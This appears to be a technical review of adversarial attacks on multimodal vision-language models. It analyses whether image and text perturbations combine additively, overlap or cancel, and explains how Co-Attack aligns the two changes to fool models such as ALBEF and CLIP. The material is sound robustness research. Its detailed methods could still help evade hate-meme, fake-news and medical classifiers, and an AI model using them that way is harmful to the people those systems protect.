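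The scale is not completely neutral either, because adding a constant to the features can change the result. If an encoder added a large constant to every feature and the next layer subtracted it, the model's predictions and the gradient would stay the same, but the features would be longer. That encoder's input would then get a larger budget and look more vulnerable. Rescaling the features doesn't cause this problem. If the encoder doubled all its features and the next layer halved its weights to compensate, the gradient would be half as long and the predicted rise in loss would stay the same.

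### Why the ranking changes

Researchers set pixel and word budgets by convention, and either budget can determine whether the image or the text looks easier to attack. *Transform to Transfer* (2026) allows changes to one word per sentence and 8/255 per image, which is four times the usual pixel budget in retrieval studies. In Guan and colleagues' experiment with ViLT on question answering, doubling the pixel budget raised the success rate by two points, while going from one word to three raised it by 32. PGD had already achieved most of its effect at 4/255, so the ranking depended mainly on the number of words. In spatial reasoning, both budgets mattered. With a two-word budget, ViLT's text looks easier to attack than its image at 4/255 but harder at 8/255.

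Image attackers have an advantage partly because gradients guide their search over every colour value at once. With BERT-Attack's 48 candidates per word, a six-word question has 288 versions with one word replaced and about 2.2 million with three. BERT-Attack's greedy search tries only a small fraction of these and may miss the most damaging combination. But when Morris and colleagues attacked BERT using only replacements that preserved the meaning, a more thorough search hardly helped. If joint models behave the same way, the shortage of such replacements limits text attacks more than the search does.

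Caption length matters too, because a limit of one changed word is strict for a paragraph but loose for a four-word phrase. A percentage limit, as in the chest X-ray study, solves this for long texts but not for short ones, since 10% of a six-word question is less than one word.

Which input is easier to attack depends on the task, because the image and text rarely carry the same amount of information about the answer. In visual question answering, the question determines what the model has to look for, so changing a few words can make it focus on the wrong part of the image. But knowing which input a model uses more is not enough to predict which is easier to attack, as the meme classifiers show.

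Attackers tend to have better access to the image model than to the text model, because many systems use public image networks. All five fake-news detectors got their image features from VGG19, which anyone can download, while their text encoders varied. Random noise rarely helps an attacker who has no model to work from, but they can rewrite a caption by hand and judge for themselves whether it keeps its meaning. Image and text attacks would be harder to separate in a meme filter that has to read the caption from the picture, because changing the pixels could also corrupt the text.

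Researchers have also studied the text side less. In 2025, Rocamora et al. described the robustness of CLIP's text encoder as unexplored, although several groups had already tried to make its image encoder robust. Some of the low success rates of text attacks may rise as the attacks improve.

### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

A fair comparison would use one model and one set of image-text pairs, and count only pairs that the model judged correctly before the attack. The image and text attackers would have the same access to the model and similar computing time. Each would use the strongest attack available for its input, with a loss suited to the task. If the text attacker may change only one word, the strongest attack could be to try every permitted replacement, which takes little computation for a short caption.

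To match the budgets, experimenters should show human judges the altered image and text together, then ask them to label the pair and say whether they notice anything wrong. The labels let the experimenters discard any change that alters the correct answer. If judges notice a pixel change of 8/255 in 10% of pairs and a one-word change in 40%, for example, comparing the two success rates favours the text attack, which was allowed a more visible change. Testing a range of budgets would show which attack succeeds more often at each level of visibility.

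Two further tests would help explain the result. Making random changes within the same budgets would show how much of the damage comes from the attacker's choices. Swapping in unrelated images or texts would show whether the model ignores the input that looks robust.

The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* describes current methods of evaluating robustness as fragmented. None of the studies above meets all these conditions. Guan and colleagues come fairly close, since they use several budgets and have white-box access to both inputs of the same models. But their volunteers judged only the altered questions, and the study did not check how visible the image changes were.

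## Do image and text attacks add up, overlap or cancel?

In a separate attack, the attacker alters the image and the text independently and submits both. This usually does more damage than either change alone, but how much more varies widely. In some experiments the damage exceeds the combined damage of the two single attacks. In others the second attack adds only about a point, and in a few the model does better than it did under one of the attacks alone.

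### Three yardsticks

Suppose an image attack alone flips a = 50% of a model's correct answers, and a text attack alone flips b = 30%. The result of using both can be compared with three figures:

| Yardstick | Formula | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | a + b | 80% |
| Independence | 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b) | 65% |
| Stronger single attack | the larger of a and b | 50% |

Suppose the image attack alone flips 50% of the model's correct answers and the text attack alone flips 30%. Together they would flip 80% if they never flipped the same answer. If they were independent, the text attack would flip 30% of the answers that stay correct under the image attack, leaving 35% correct (70% of 50%) and 65% flipped. A joint attack that flips 70% is stronger than independent attacks would be. The attacks overlap if the joint attack flips 58%, and they cancel if it flips only 45%, because changing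 the text has then corrected some answers that the image attack alone made wrong.

A joint success rate above or below the rate expected under independence does not show how the attacks interact inside the model. In a late-fusion model that adds an image score and a text score, an image attack and a text attack might each lower the correct label's lead by 2. If every pair has a lead of 3.2, each attack fails alone but the two together flip every label. The rate expected under independence is zero, yet the two effects simply add. If half the pairs instead have a lead of 1 and the other half a lead of 10, each attack alone flips the first half, and so do both together. The joint rate is then 50%, below the 75% expected under independence, because the attacks overlap on the same weak pairs.

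Totals can also mask cancellation. If the image attack flips 50 answers, the text attack flips 30 others and the joint attack flips 60, the joint attack does better than either single attack, yet at least 20 of the answers flipped by a single attack are correct again when both inputs are changed. Detecting this requires results for each image-text pair, and the studies below publish almost only totals.

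A further difficulty is that one attack may leave the other nothing to break. When Evtimov and colleagues had full access to meme classifiers with grid features, their image attack flipped 98% of the correct answers, so a text attack could add at most two points. Accuracy has a floor for the same reason. If a model scores 90% with no attack, 50% under an image attack and 36% under a text attack, the two drops add up to 94 points, which is more than it has to lose. Independence gives a possible figure:

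expected score = (score under image attack × score under text attack) / score with no attack

Here that is 50 × 36 / 90 = 20%. The formula is exact only if the attacks never turn wrong answers into right ones. It is a rough guide for F1, because F1 is not a share of answers.

### A chest X-ray classifier under both attacks

*Assessing the adversarial robustness of multimodal medical AI systems* reports the most detailed test with FGSM, PGD and synonym replacement. It uses 3,999 cases, each with a frontal X-ray, a lateral X-ray and a written report. The researchers trained on 80% of the cases, leaving about 800 for testing. They built an early-fusion, a late-fusion and an ensemble classifier, each using SE-ResNet-154 for images and Bio_ClinicalBERT for text.

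They attacked the images with FGSM and ten-step PGD, at ε = 0.03 (about 8/255) and at an extreme 0.2. One text attack replaced words with synonyms from WordNet and the other deleted half the words. Unlike TextFooler, neither text attack searches for the most damaging change. The table gives the F1 scores. For the joint attacks, which all used ε = 0.03, the figure in brackets is the score expected if the image and text attacks had independent effects.

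| Attack | Early fusion | Late fusion | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.94 | 93.73 | 91.88 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.03 | 93.65 | 93.32 | 84.45 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.2 | 83.48 | 79.05 | 48.00 |
| PGD, ε = 0.03 | 90.54 | 92.25 | 14.65 |
| PGD, ε = 0.2 | 18.67 | 83.51 | 3.97 |
| Synonyms | 49.60 | 33.04 | 57.22 |
| Half the words deleted | 79.94 | 79.68 | 80.66 |
| FGSM and synonyms | 31.10 (48.9) | 42.78 (32.9) | 29.81 (52.6) |
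| PGD and synonyms | 12.54 (47.3) | 31.34 (32.5) | 0.70 (9.1) |
| FGSM and deletion | 58.16 (78.9) | 55.16 (79.3) | 53.88 (74.1) |
| PGD and deletion | 46.56 (76.2) | 48.05 (78.4) | 9.86 (12.9) |

In ten of the twelve joint attacks, the score is at least three points lower than expected if the image and text attacks acted independently. The gap is largest for the early-fusion classifier, which loses 4.4 points to PGD alone, 45.3 to synonyms alone and 82.4 to both together. This is consistent with PGD reducing the correct label's lead in most cases without overturning it. The lead would be large enough to withstand PGD while the report is intact, but not once synonyms have weakened the report's contribution.

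Late fusion with FGSM and synonyms is the exception. Synonyms alone leave an F1 of 33.04, and adding FGSM raises it to 42.78, so the two attacks cancel. One possible reason is that FGSM takes a single large step, which can overshoot and sometimes make an X-ray easier to classify. That would hardly matter while the report determines the answer, but it could help once the report is garbled. PGD, which recomputes its direction at each step, gave no such improvement. Combined with synonyms, it left an F1 of 31.34, close to what we would expect if the two attacks acted independently.

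The late-fusion classifier depends mostly on the report. PGD at ε = 0.03 reduced an image-only classifier's F1 to zero but lowered the late-fusion classifier's by only 1.5 points. The ensemble, which doesn't weight its two classifiers, lost 77 points to the same attack. Its separate drops from PGD and from synonyms add up to 111.9 points, but its F1 was only 91.88 before the attacks. Since F1 can't fall below zero, the two attacks together couldn't lower it by the full sum.

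The X-ray study reports no error bars or repeated runs. In its transfer test, the ensemble scored about two points higher on X-rays altered to fool the early-fusion classifier than on unaltered ones, which suggests that differences of two points mean little. The 9.74-point cancellation is probably too large to be due to chance alone. But a different random choice of synonyms would change the score somewhat, and the researchers tested replacing both 20% and 40% of the words without stating which share the table uses.

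Many of the synonyms also garbled the reports. One altered report mentions "cold-shoulder megacardia", presumably from "slight cardiomegaly", with "slight" replaced by a synonym for "snub". Another describes the pleural spaces around the lungs as "unmortgaged", apparently a synonym for "clear" in the sense of debt-free. Deleting half the words harmed the classifiers much less than replacing at most 40% of them, so the synonyms seem to have misled the classifiers rather than just removed information. The joint results therefore measure how an image attack combines with a garbled report, which is easier for the attacker than combining it with a faithful rewording.

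The researchers conclude that joint models resist attacks better than models with one input. Their figures support this for image attacks, where the intact report helps, but not for text attacks. A text-only classifier kept an F1 of 37.32 under synonym substitution and 81.08 under deletion, both slightly higher than the late-fusion classifier's scores.

### Visual entailment: a second attack that seems to get in the way

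Zhang and colleagues report another case of cancellation, which they call a "1+1<1" effect. In their example, an image attack changes ALBEF's answer from "entailment" to "contradiction", but when they also replace a word in the sentence, ALBEF goes back to the right answer.

The totals show the same pattern. The table gives success rates for attacks aimed at the model's output scores. The image attack has a pixel budget of 2/255, and the text attack is BERT-Attack with one replaced word.

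| Attack | ALBEF | TCL |
|---|---|---|
| Image only, PGD | 77.30 | 72.47 |
| Image only, PGD with momentum | 76.58 | 71.80 |
| Image only, PGD with scaled copies of the image | 70.18 | 68.89 |
| Image only, older attack with a different optimizer | 58.21 | 51.88 |
| Image and text, separate attack | 70.57 | 66.46 |

Attacking the text as well as the image lowers the success rate by 6.7 points for ALBEF and 6.0 for TCL, compared with plain PGD on the image alone. The paper does not define its success rate, but the comparison holds because all the attacks start from the same models and the same pairs. The drop is more striking because some of the replaced words probably made a true sentence false, which would count as a success for the attacker.

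But the image half of the separate attack may have differed from plain PGD. Plain PGD raises the loss for the correct label. The paper states only that the separate attack targets the output scores, and in its original form that attack pushes the model's representation away from where it started. If it did the same with the output scores, part of the drop in strength came from a weaker image attack, not from the altered sentence. Changing the image optimizer alone shifts ALBEF's rate by seven points, as much as the supposed cancellation. Running the separate attack's image half alone would settle this, but the table doesn't include that run.

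Attacks aimed at embeddings have been run on text alone, images alone and both. The separate attack on both always has a higher success rate than either single attack. When the target is the full joint embedding, the success rates for ALBEF are 33.2% for text, 42.3% for images and 52.7% for both. For TCL, they are 37.2%, 32.9% and 49.9%.

The attacks overlap under either of two likely readings of these rates. If the rates are shares of originally correct answers that flipped, independent attacks would together flip 61.4% for ALBEF and 57.9% for TCL, more than the combined attacks did. If the rates are points of accuracy lost, as the retrieval figures in the same paper appear to be, the expected loss depends on the accuracy before the attack. The strongest attack in the paper lowered ALBEF's accuracy by 79.27 points, so its original accuracy was at least 79.27%. Independent attacks would then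 lower it by at least 57.8 points, still more than the 52.7 observed. The same holds for TCL and the other three embedding targets. The conclusion would be uncertain only if the rates also counted pairs that the model had misjudged before the attack.

In visual grounding, too, attacking both inputs beat either single attack, but sometimes only slightly. In one subset, the image attack alone succeeded in 10.0% of cases and the separate attack on both inputs in 11.0%.

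### Retrieval: close to independence, or above it

In image-text retrieval, attacking both inputs nearly always does more damage than attacking one. When Zhang and colleagues attacked the summary tokens of ALBEF's two encoders on Flickr30K, recall at rank 1 for caption search fell by 10.1 points with altered text, 48.7 with altered images and 64.8 with both. The combined drop is six points larger than the sum of the other two. On MSCOCO, the combined attack also lowered recall more than it would have if the image and text attacks acted independently, though by a smaller margin, assuming ALBEF's recall before the attack was the 77.6% that Tian and colleagues report.

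The results for attacks on ALBEF's full joint embedding suggest how uncertain these figures are. The separate attack scores 65.7 on the same search. The image attack alone scores 60.0 in one of the paper's tables and 66.1 in another, although both tables appear to describe the same attack. Depending on the table, adding the text attack either raises the score by almost six points or makes almost no difference.

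Lu and colleagues repeated the three attacks on Flickr30K with a smaller PGD step. The text attack was BERT-Attack, which changed one word. The success rates fall from rank 1 to rank 10, which suggests that they count flips, so the independence formula applies directly.

| Model | Search for | Image | Text | Both | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF | captions | 52.5% | 11.6% | 65.7% | 58.0% |
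| ALBEF | images | 58.7% | 27.5% | 74.0% | 70.0% |
| TCL | captions | 77.9% | 14.5% | 84.7% | 81.1% |
| TCL | images | 79.5% | 29.2% | 86.1% | 85.5% |
| CLIP, vision transformer | captions | 70.9% | 28.3% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| CLIP, vision transformer | images | 78.6% | 39.1% | 86.8% | 87.0% |
| CLIP, convolutional network | captions | 86.5% | 30.4% | 91.4% | 90.6% |
| CLIP, convolutional network | images | 92.3% | 40.1% | 95.4% | 95.4% |

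For both versions of CLIP, the joint attack's success rate is within one point of the rate expected if the image and text attacks acted independently. For the fused models, it exceeds the expected rate by up to 7.7 points. Fusion may explain the difference, but the joint attack also has less room to exceed the expected rate on CLIP. On the convolutional version, the image attack alone displaced 92.3% of the correct images, so even a perfect joint attack would exceed the expected rate by less than five points.

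The joint attack's advantage on fused models also depends on what it targets. When Lu and colleagues targeted the separate encoders of ALBEF and TCL, the joint attack did better in all eight comparisons than expected if the image and text attacks acted independently. Its results against the joint embedding ranged from 5.9 points below that baseline to 5.2 points above it.

Image and text attacks combine less well on a model other than the one they were made for. Lu and colleagues altered images and captions to fool ALBEF, then tried them on the convolutional version of CLIP. In caption search, the altered images alone fooled CLIP in 10.34% of cases, the altered captions alone in 32.69%, and both together in 32.82%, a gain of about one query over the captions alone. In image search, the captions alone did slightly better than the pair, at 46.11% against 45.49%.

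Lu and colleagues nevertheless state that attacking both inputs transfers consistently better than attacking one. Their figures support this for transfer between ALBEF and TCL, which share an architecture. In caption search, attacks made on TCL succeeded against ALBEF in 6.2% of cases when only the image was altered, 11.9% when only the caption was, and 20.1% when both were, again more than the sum. Between fused models and CLIP, the altered captions account for nearly all of the attacks' success.

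### Memes and fake news

*Understanding Adversarial Weakness in Vision-Language Models* shows the clearest overlap. It attacked CLIP on hateful memes, where the model's F1 was 75.00 before any attack. FGSM lowered F1 by 11.00 points when applied to the image, 11.45 when applied to the text and 12.40 when applied to both. With PGD, the drops were 12.66, 12.71 and 13.88. Adding the second attack lowered F1 by only about one more point, when it would have lowered it by nine or ten if the attacks were independent.

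The overlap might arise because each attack alone already left the classifier guessing. But attacks that follow the gradient of the label loss can push a classifier well below guessing, as Su and Balogh's PGD did with CLIP on other tasks. All six scores here stop between 61 and 64, which suggests that the attacks were weak or did not target the label. The text attack also used gradients instead of replacing words, so the overlap may not carry over to TextFooler or BERT-Attack.

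On the same memes, Evtimov and colleagues found much larger gains. They combined the altered image and the altered caption from attackers with the same level of access. With access only to the training data, the combined attack fooled one classifier, ConcatBERT, on 73% of the memes it had judged correctly, and another, MMBT, on 67%. At this level of access, altered images alone had fooled the classifiers on 44% on average, and character edits to the caption on 16–19%. If the two attacks succeeded independently, combining them would give 53–55%, and adding their rates gives only 60–63%.

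The comparison is not quite fair, because it sets the two worst-hit of six classifiers against averages. If the image attack alone had fooled ConcatBERT 67% of the time, the joint attack's 73% would be no higher than expected from two independent attacks. But Evtimov and colleagues note that neither classifier stood out under single attacks, so the joint attack probably was stronger than independent attacks would be. These classifiers were also right only about 60% of the time before any attack, so many of their correct answers must have had small leads, which two modest attacks together can overturn.

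Chen and colleagues give one example of the same effect. They took a fake news post that a detector called MVAE had caught, added a patch to its picture and replaced a word in its text. Each change alone failed, but together they got the post past the detector. Their overall results for five detectors are harder to interpret. They combined FGSM with VIPER's character swaps and conclude that detectors do worse under joint attacks than under single ones. But they report accuracy falling to nearly 40% in the experiment that includes the joint attack, and to about 30% under image attacks alone in another. Taken literally, these figures would mean that the attacks cancel, but both are rounded descriptions of bar charts and the settings may differ.

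#### Twelve pairs of disturbances

*Rainbow Noise* (Tong, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for detecting hateful memes about LGBTQ people, covers a wider range of combinations, pairing each of four caption changes with each of three image changes and testing all twelve pairs on 1,003 memes. The caption changes are typos, HotFlip's character edits, short trigger phrases placed before the text, and back-translation (paraphrasing a caption by translating it into another language and back). The image changes are a universal perturbation (one fixed pattern added to every image), common corruptions such as blur, and random mixtures of mild distortions. The benchmark does not include FGSM, PGD or TextFooler.

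Back-translation with common corruptions gave opposite results on two detectors. MemeCLIP builds on CLIP, and MemeBLIP2 on a newer model named BLIP-2.

| Change | MemeCLIP accuracy | MemeBLIP2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.4% | 75.7% |
| Back-translated caption | 74.3% | 71.9% |
| Corrupted image | 72.4% | 73.8% |
| Both | 66.4% | 74.2% |

On MemeCLIP, a paraphrase that is harmless alone and an image corruption that is mildly harmful alone together lower accuracy by 8.0 points. On MemeBLIP2, corrupting the image appears to undo most of the damage from the paraphrase. Other pairs of attacks on MemeCLIP variously add up, overlap or cancel. For example, typos and image corruptions overlap, while adding the universal perturbation to HotFlip's edits raises accuracy from 70.8% to 72.6%.

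Most of these differences are too small to interpret. *Rainbow Noise* reports MemeBLIP2's accuracy on unaltered memes as 75.7% in one table and 76.8% in another, so a 1.1-point difference can appear without any attack. The eight-point drop for MemeCLIP is harder to dismiss, but back-translation lowered that model's accuracy by at least 4.5 points with every image change, including the universal perturbation, which had slightly improved accuracy when used alone. The paraphrases in the joint runs may therefore have differed from those in the text-only run, and in that case little of the drop would come from an interaction between the attacks.

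The benchmark also shows that a smaller drop in accuracy doesn't always mean higher accuracy under attack. Tong and colleagues added a module to MemeBLIP2 that cleans up text embeddings, and report that it made the detector the most robust of the three. The module cut the average loss over the twelve pairs from 3.7 points to 2.0, but it also lowered accuracy without attacks from 75.7% to 73.0%. As a result, average accuracy under attack fell from 72.0% to 71.0%.

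*HateProof* tested a joint attack that added the word "love" in tiny letters and black and white specks to the picture. For a detector that joins a text network and an image network, the word alone lowered macro-F1 on misogynist memes by 0.1% and the specks alone by 5–6%, but the two together lowered it by 16.5%. Since this system reads the caption from the picture, the specks may have corrupted the text as well. On other datasets, how the joint attack compares with the specks alone depends on whether it used the light or heavy version of the specks, which *HateProof* does not specify. For the detector UNITER on memes about COVID-19 and the US election, the joint attack caused a 6.6% loss, compared with 4.9% for the light specks alone and 16.6% for the heavy specks alone.

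### The cases sorted

The table counts results within about a point of the prediction as independent.

| Result | Case | Text attack | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger than independent | X-ray study, early fusion and ensemble, all joint attacks | WordNet synonyms; deletion | No error bars, meanings altered |
| Stronger than independent | X-ray study, late fusion with deletion | Deletion | No error bars, meanings altered |
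| Stronger than independent | Lu and colleagues, ALBEF and TCL, aimed at the encoders | BERT-Attack | TCL's image search is within a point |
| Probably stronger | Evtimov and colleagues, two meme classifiers | Character edits | Single rates are averages over other classifiers too |
| Probably stronger | Tong and colleagues, MemeCLIP | Back-translation | Paraphrases may differ between runs |
| Probably stronger | *HateProof*, misogynist memes, joined networks | Added word | Specks may also corrupt the text |
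| Independent | Lu and colleagues, both versions of CLIP | BERT-Attack | Little room above the image attack |
| Independent | X-ray study, late fusion, PGD | WordNet synonyms | No error bars |
| Overlapping | Zhang and colleagues, entailment, aimed at embeddings | BERT-Attack | Success rate undefined |
| Overlapping | *Understanding Adversarial Weakness in Vision-Language Models* | FGSM and PGD | Attacks probably weak |
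| Overlapping | Lu and colleagues, from ALBEF to convolutional CLIP | BERT-Attack | Image search cancels very slightly |
| Cancelling | X-ray study, late fusion, FGSM | WordNet synonyms | One result of twelve, no error bars |
| Probably cancelling | Zhang and colleagues, entailment, aimed at output scores | BERT-Attack | Image attacks may differ |
| Possibly cancelling | Tong and colleagues, MemeBLIP2 | Back-translation | Differences of about two points |
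| Unclear | Chen and colleagues, five news detectors | VIPER | Totals only in rounded form |

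## Why can two attacks work against each other?

In the visual entailment test by Zhang and colleagues, PGD on the image alone fooled ALBEF and TCL more often than combining separately computed attacks on the image and text. Their explanation is that, in a fused model, each attack shifts the joint embedding of the image and text, and if the two shifts point in very different directions, one partly undoes the other.

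### The angle between two shifts

Suppose the image attack shifts the embedding by an arrow of length a, and the text attack by an arrow of length b at an angle β to it. Placed end to end, the arrows give the combined shift. The text arrow has a part of length b cos β along the image arrow and a part of length b sin β at right angles to it. Pythagoras' theorem then gives

length² = (a + b cos β)² + (b sin β)² = a² + b² + 2ab cos β

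With an image shift of 3 and a text shift of 1, the combined shift has these lengths:

| Angle between the shifts | Length of the combined shift |
|---|---|
| 0° | 4.00 |
| 60° | 3.61 |
| 90° | 3.16 |
| 150° | 2.19 |
| 180° | 2.00 |

The combined shift is shorter than the image shift alone when b² + 2ab cos β is negative, or cos β < −b/(2a). Here −b/(2a) is −1/6, so changing the text as well shortens the shift when β exceeds about 99.6°. If both shifts had the same length, the limit would be 120°.

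On the entailment data, Zhang and colleagues found that these angles were spread over the whole range from 0° to 180° under the separate attack. In an embedding of several hundred numbers, two random directions are nearly always within about ten degrees of a right angle, so the wide spread suggests that both attacks move the embedding mainly along a few shared directions, sometimes the same way and sometimes opposite ways.

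A text attack may also move the embedding further than an image attack does. *Visual Semantic Entropy* (2026) compares ordinary changes, not attacks, in a model that combines an image and a question into one embedding. Rewording the question moved the embedding further than disturbing the image did. In such a model, adding an image attack could weaken a text attack.

### Co-Attack as a test

If bad angles cause the cancellation, an attack that chooses a better angle should do more damage, and Zhang and colleagues designed Co-Attack to choose one. It changes the text first, because a caption has few acceptable replacements and the attacker cannot precisely control their effect. BERT-Attack replaces the word whose substitution moves the joint embedding furthest with the image unchanged. PGD then alters the image with the new text in place.

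Let m(i, t) be the joint embedding of image i and text t, with i′ and t′ for the altered versions. PGD tries to maximize

D[m(i′, t′), m(i, t′)] + α · D[m(i′, t′), m(i, t)]

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The term on the left measures how far the altered image moves the embedding from where the new text has put it. The term on the right measures how far the embedding has moved from its original position in total.

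A one-number embedding shows why the attack needs the total distance. Suppose the embedding starts at 0 and the new text moves it to 1. If the image attack can then move it by 3 in either direction, it ends at 4 or −2. The left-hand term measures a distance of 3 in both cases, but the total distance is 4 in the first and 2 in the second, so only the right-hand term directs PGD toward 4.

Under Co-Attack, most of the measured angles fell between 0° and 90°. The table gives the success rates. The retrieval rates are at rank 1 and are probably points of recall lost.

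| Model and task | Image only, PGD | Separate attack | Co-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF, entailment | 77.3 | 70.6 | 79.3 |
| TCL, entailment | 72.5 | 66.5 | 76.4 |
| ALBEF, caption search, Flickr30K | 66.1 | 65.7 | 70.6 |
| ALBEF, caption search, MSCOCO | 54.3 | 60.5 | 58.8 |
| CLIP (vision transformer), caption search, Flickr30K | 56.2 | 64.0 | 73.8 |
| CLIP (vision transformer), caption search, MSCOCO | 41.4 | 46.3 | 51.0 |

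On entailment, Co-Attack beats the separate attack by 8.7 points for ALBEF and 10.0 for TCL. It beats the image attack alone by only 2.0 and 4.0 points, so most of its advantage over the separate attack comes from removing the conflict between the image and text changes. On MSCOCO, Co-Attack does slightly worse against ALBEF than the separate attack. A separate attack aimed at ALBEF's two encoders scores 65.0, higher than both, so the choice of which embedding to attack mattered more there than coordinating the two changes.

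These results support the angle account only indirectly. Zhang and colleagues measured the angles between embedding shifts, but the attacks behind the entailment success rates targeted the model's output scores. They also do not compare the angles for pairs that fooled the model with those for pairs that did not. If the account is right, the angles should be largest for pairs that fooled the model under the image attack alone but not under the separate attack.

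Zhang and colleagues also varied α from 0 to 5 to see how much it contributes to the attack. On entailment with ALBEF, the attack was stronger with any α above 0 than with α = 0, and about equally strong from 1 upwards. They found the same for CLIP on MSCOCO. They published these results only as curves, so the size of the improvement is hard to judge.

### Why the best angle is reversed for aligned models

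CLIP has no joint embedding, so an attacker wants to move the image embedding and the text embedding apart. If both move the same distance in the same direction, they stay as close as before. The change in their separation is the difference between the two shifts, and its length follows from the same formula with a minus sign:

length² = a² + b² − 2ab cos γ

Here γ is the angle between the image shift and the text shift. If the shifts have lengths 3 and 1, the length of their difference is 2.65 at 60°, 3.16 at 90° and 3.90 at 150°. Of these angles, 150° is the worst for attacking a fused model and the best for attacking an aligned one.

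For CLIP, Co-Attack changes the text first. PGD then moves the image embedding away from both its original position and the embedding of the new text. Zhang and colleagues found that the angles became larger, as intended. With α = 0, the image attack ignores the text, so Co-Attack becomes the same as the separate attack. The ablation on CLIP therefore shows that coordination helps, but not that the angle is the reason.

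The formula treats the two embeddings as if they started at the same point. Zhang and colleagues describe a matching pair as close together, but Sawai and Zhou (2026) point out in *GapAttack* that images and texts occupy separate regions of the embedding space in models like CLIP. Two embeddings that start apart can get closer by moving in opposite directions. For example, if the image is at 0 and the text at 5, moving the image to 3 and the text to 4 reduces the gap from 5 to 1, although the angle between the shifts is 180°. An attacker therefore has to choose both directions based on where the embeddings start.

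### When length is a poor guide

A long shift may not change the model's answer, as with Su and Balogh's attacks on CLIP. A second attack can even lengthen the shift and restore the right answer, because the answer depends on how far the embedding moves towards the decision boundary. Suppose an embedding has two numbers, both 0 at first, and the answer changes once the first number exceeds 2.5. An image attack shifts the embedding by (2.6, 1.5), a distance of 3.0, which changes the answer. A text attack shifts it by (−0.5, 0.87), a distance of 1.0 at right angles to the image shift. Together they move it to (2.1, 2.37), a longer distance of 3.17, but the right answer returns because the text attack has brought the first number back below 2.5.

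Sawai and Zhou provide some evidence that position matters as well as distance. They attacked ImageBind, an encoder that resembles CLIP but also accepts sound. Using PGD with a large budget, ε = 32/255, they moved the embeddings of 100 images towards the text for a wrong class. They then passed each embedding to a captioning model and counted the attack as successful if the wrong class was among the ten best matches for the caption.

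When the cosine similarity to the wrong text rose from 0.6 to 0.7, the success rate fell from 48% to 45%, a difference of only three images. Comparing two attacks that both reached 0.7 is more informative. The one that also kept the embedding nearer to the usual region for images succeeded in 56% of cases, compared with 45% for the one that optimized only similarity. These attacks changed only images, so they test the link between distance and damage but not the effect of combining two attacks.

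The shifts caused by two attacks on a fused model also need not add up. Suppose a model multiplies an image feature of 2 by a text feature of 3, and a positive product means "entailment", the correct answer. The image attack alone lowers the image feature to −1, so the product is −3 and the answer is wrong. The text attack alone lowers the text feature to −1, so the product is −2 and the answer is also wrong. With both attacks, the product is (−1) × (−1) = 1, and the answer is right. The separate attacks shift the product in the same direction, by −9 and −8, which add up to −17, but together they shift it by only −5.

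ALBEF combines its inputs by cross-attention, which computes a weighted average of features from different parts of the image for each word. Suppose the attacker has shifted the features of one patch by 5, and that patch has a weight of 0.8 for the word "dog". The patch then shifts the average for "dog" by 4. If the text attack replaces "dog" with "canine", and the patch's weight for "canine" is 0.2, the shift is only 1. The image attack loses most of its effect because the attacker designed it for "dog".

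Co-Attack would also solve this problem, because it computes the image change with the new word in place. Its advantage over the separate attack could therefore come from using an up-to-date image change rather than from a better angle. The ablation on ALBEF helps separate the two explanations, since PGD works with the new text even when α = 0. The further improvement with a larger α must come from rewarding the total shift, the remedy that follows from the angle explanation. A table of the ablation results would show how much of the 8.7 points each explanation accounts for.

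A word substitution can also undo the effect of an image attack by making the caption fit more images. Suppose PGD makes the model mistake a dog for a cat, so it rejects the caption "a dog on a beach". If the text attack replaces "dog" with "pet", the model can correctly answer "entailment" again, because the new caption fits either animal.

If the text attack instead replaces "dog" with "cat", the caption becomes false, but a model that misclassifies the dog as a cat will still output "entailment". Zhang and colleagues tested only pairs whose original answer was "entailment", so this would presumably count as a failed attack, even though the model's answer for the altered pair is wrong. Some of the apparent cancellation could come from such cases. Checking would require people to label the altered pairs.

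### Saturation and competing wrong answers

One attack may cause so many errors that the other can add almost none. This saturation could explain why adding a text attack sometimes makes little difference, but not why the model recovers.

Competing wrong answers can explain a recovery. Entailment has three labels, so an image attack may push the model towards "contradiction" while a text attack pushes it towards "neutral". Suppose the two attacks change the scores as follows, and their effects add:

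| Attack | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Image | 5 | −1 | 6 |
| Text | 5 | 6 | −1 |
| Both | 5 | 3 | 3 |

Each attack succeeds alone, but when they are combined, the correct answer, "entailment", still has the highest score. The angle between the two shifts is about 164°, so pushing toward different wrong answers may cause a large angle rather than be a separate explanation for the cancellation. The attacks cancel only because each lowers the score that the other raises. If the image attack left "neutral" at 2 and the text attack left "contradiction" at 2, both wrong answers would reach 6 and the model would still be wrong.

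This explanation cannot cover tasks with only one wrong answer, such as the two-label X-ray task in which FGSM and synonyms cancelled.

Chen and Ghadiyaram (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning*, directly tested attacks that push toward competing answers, though with sound and image instead of image and text. They added speech, on-screen text, or both to video clips, and each addition named a wrong answer. These changes are much more obvious than those made by PGD or TextFooler. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a model that takes in video and sound, on questions about what is visible or audible in a clip, with accuracy losses in percentage points.

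| Added to the clip | Visual questions: accuracy lost | Visual questions: attacker's answer given | Audio questions: accuracy lost | Audio questions: attacker's answer given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | 12.9 | 24.3% | 12.1 | 34.9% |
| On-screen text | 35.2 | 50.3% | 13.2 | 46.2% |
| Both, naming the same answer | 60.3 | 83.1% | 33.5 | 83.4% |
| Both, naming different answers | 56.1 | 20.5% (speech), 57.6% (text) | 29.9 | 21.2% (speech), 27.1% (text) |

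When speech and text name the same answer, they strongly reinforce each other. When they name different answers, they compete, most clearly on audio questions, where each succeeds less often than it does alone. Conflicting attacks are weaker, as Chen and Ghadiyaram conclude, if the attacker wants a particular answer. But the model still makes many more mistakes than under either attack alone. On both kinds of question, its accuracy falls by more than the two separate losses added together.

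Two of Google's Gemini models are exceptions on visual questions. Gemini 3.7 Flash lost 3.1 points of accuracy with on-screen text alone, but only 2.1 when speech named a different answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 1.5 and 1.2 points, respectively. These differences are small, so the study gives little reason to expect that competing targets will usually restore the right answer. Any wrong answer counts as a success for the attacks on ALBEF and TCL, so competing targets alone may not weaken them much.

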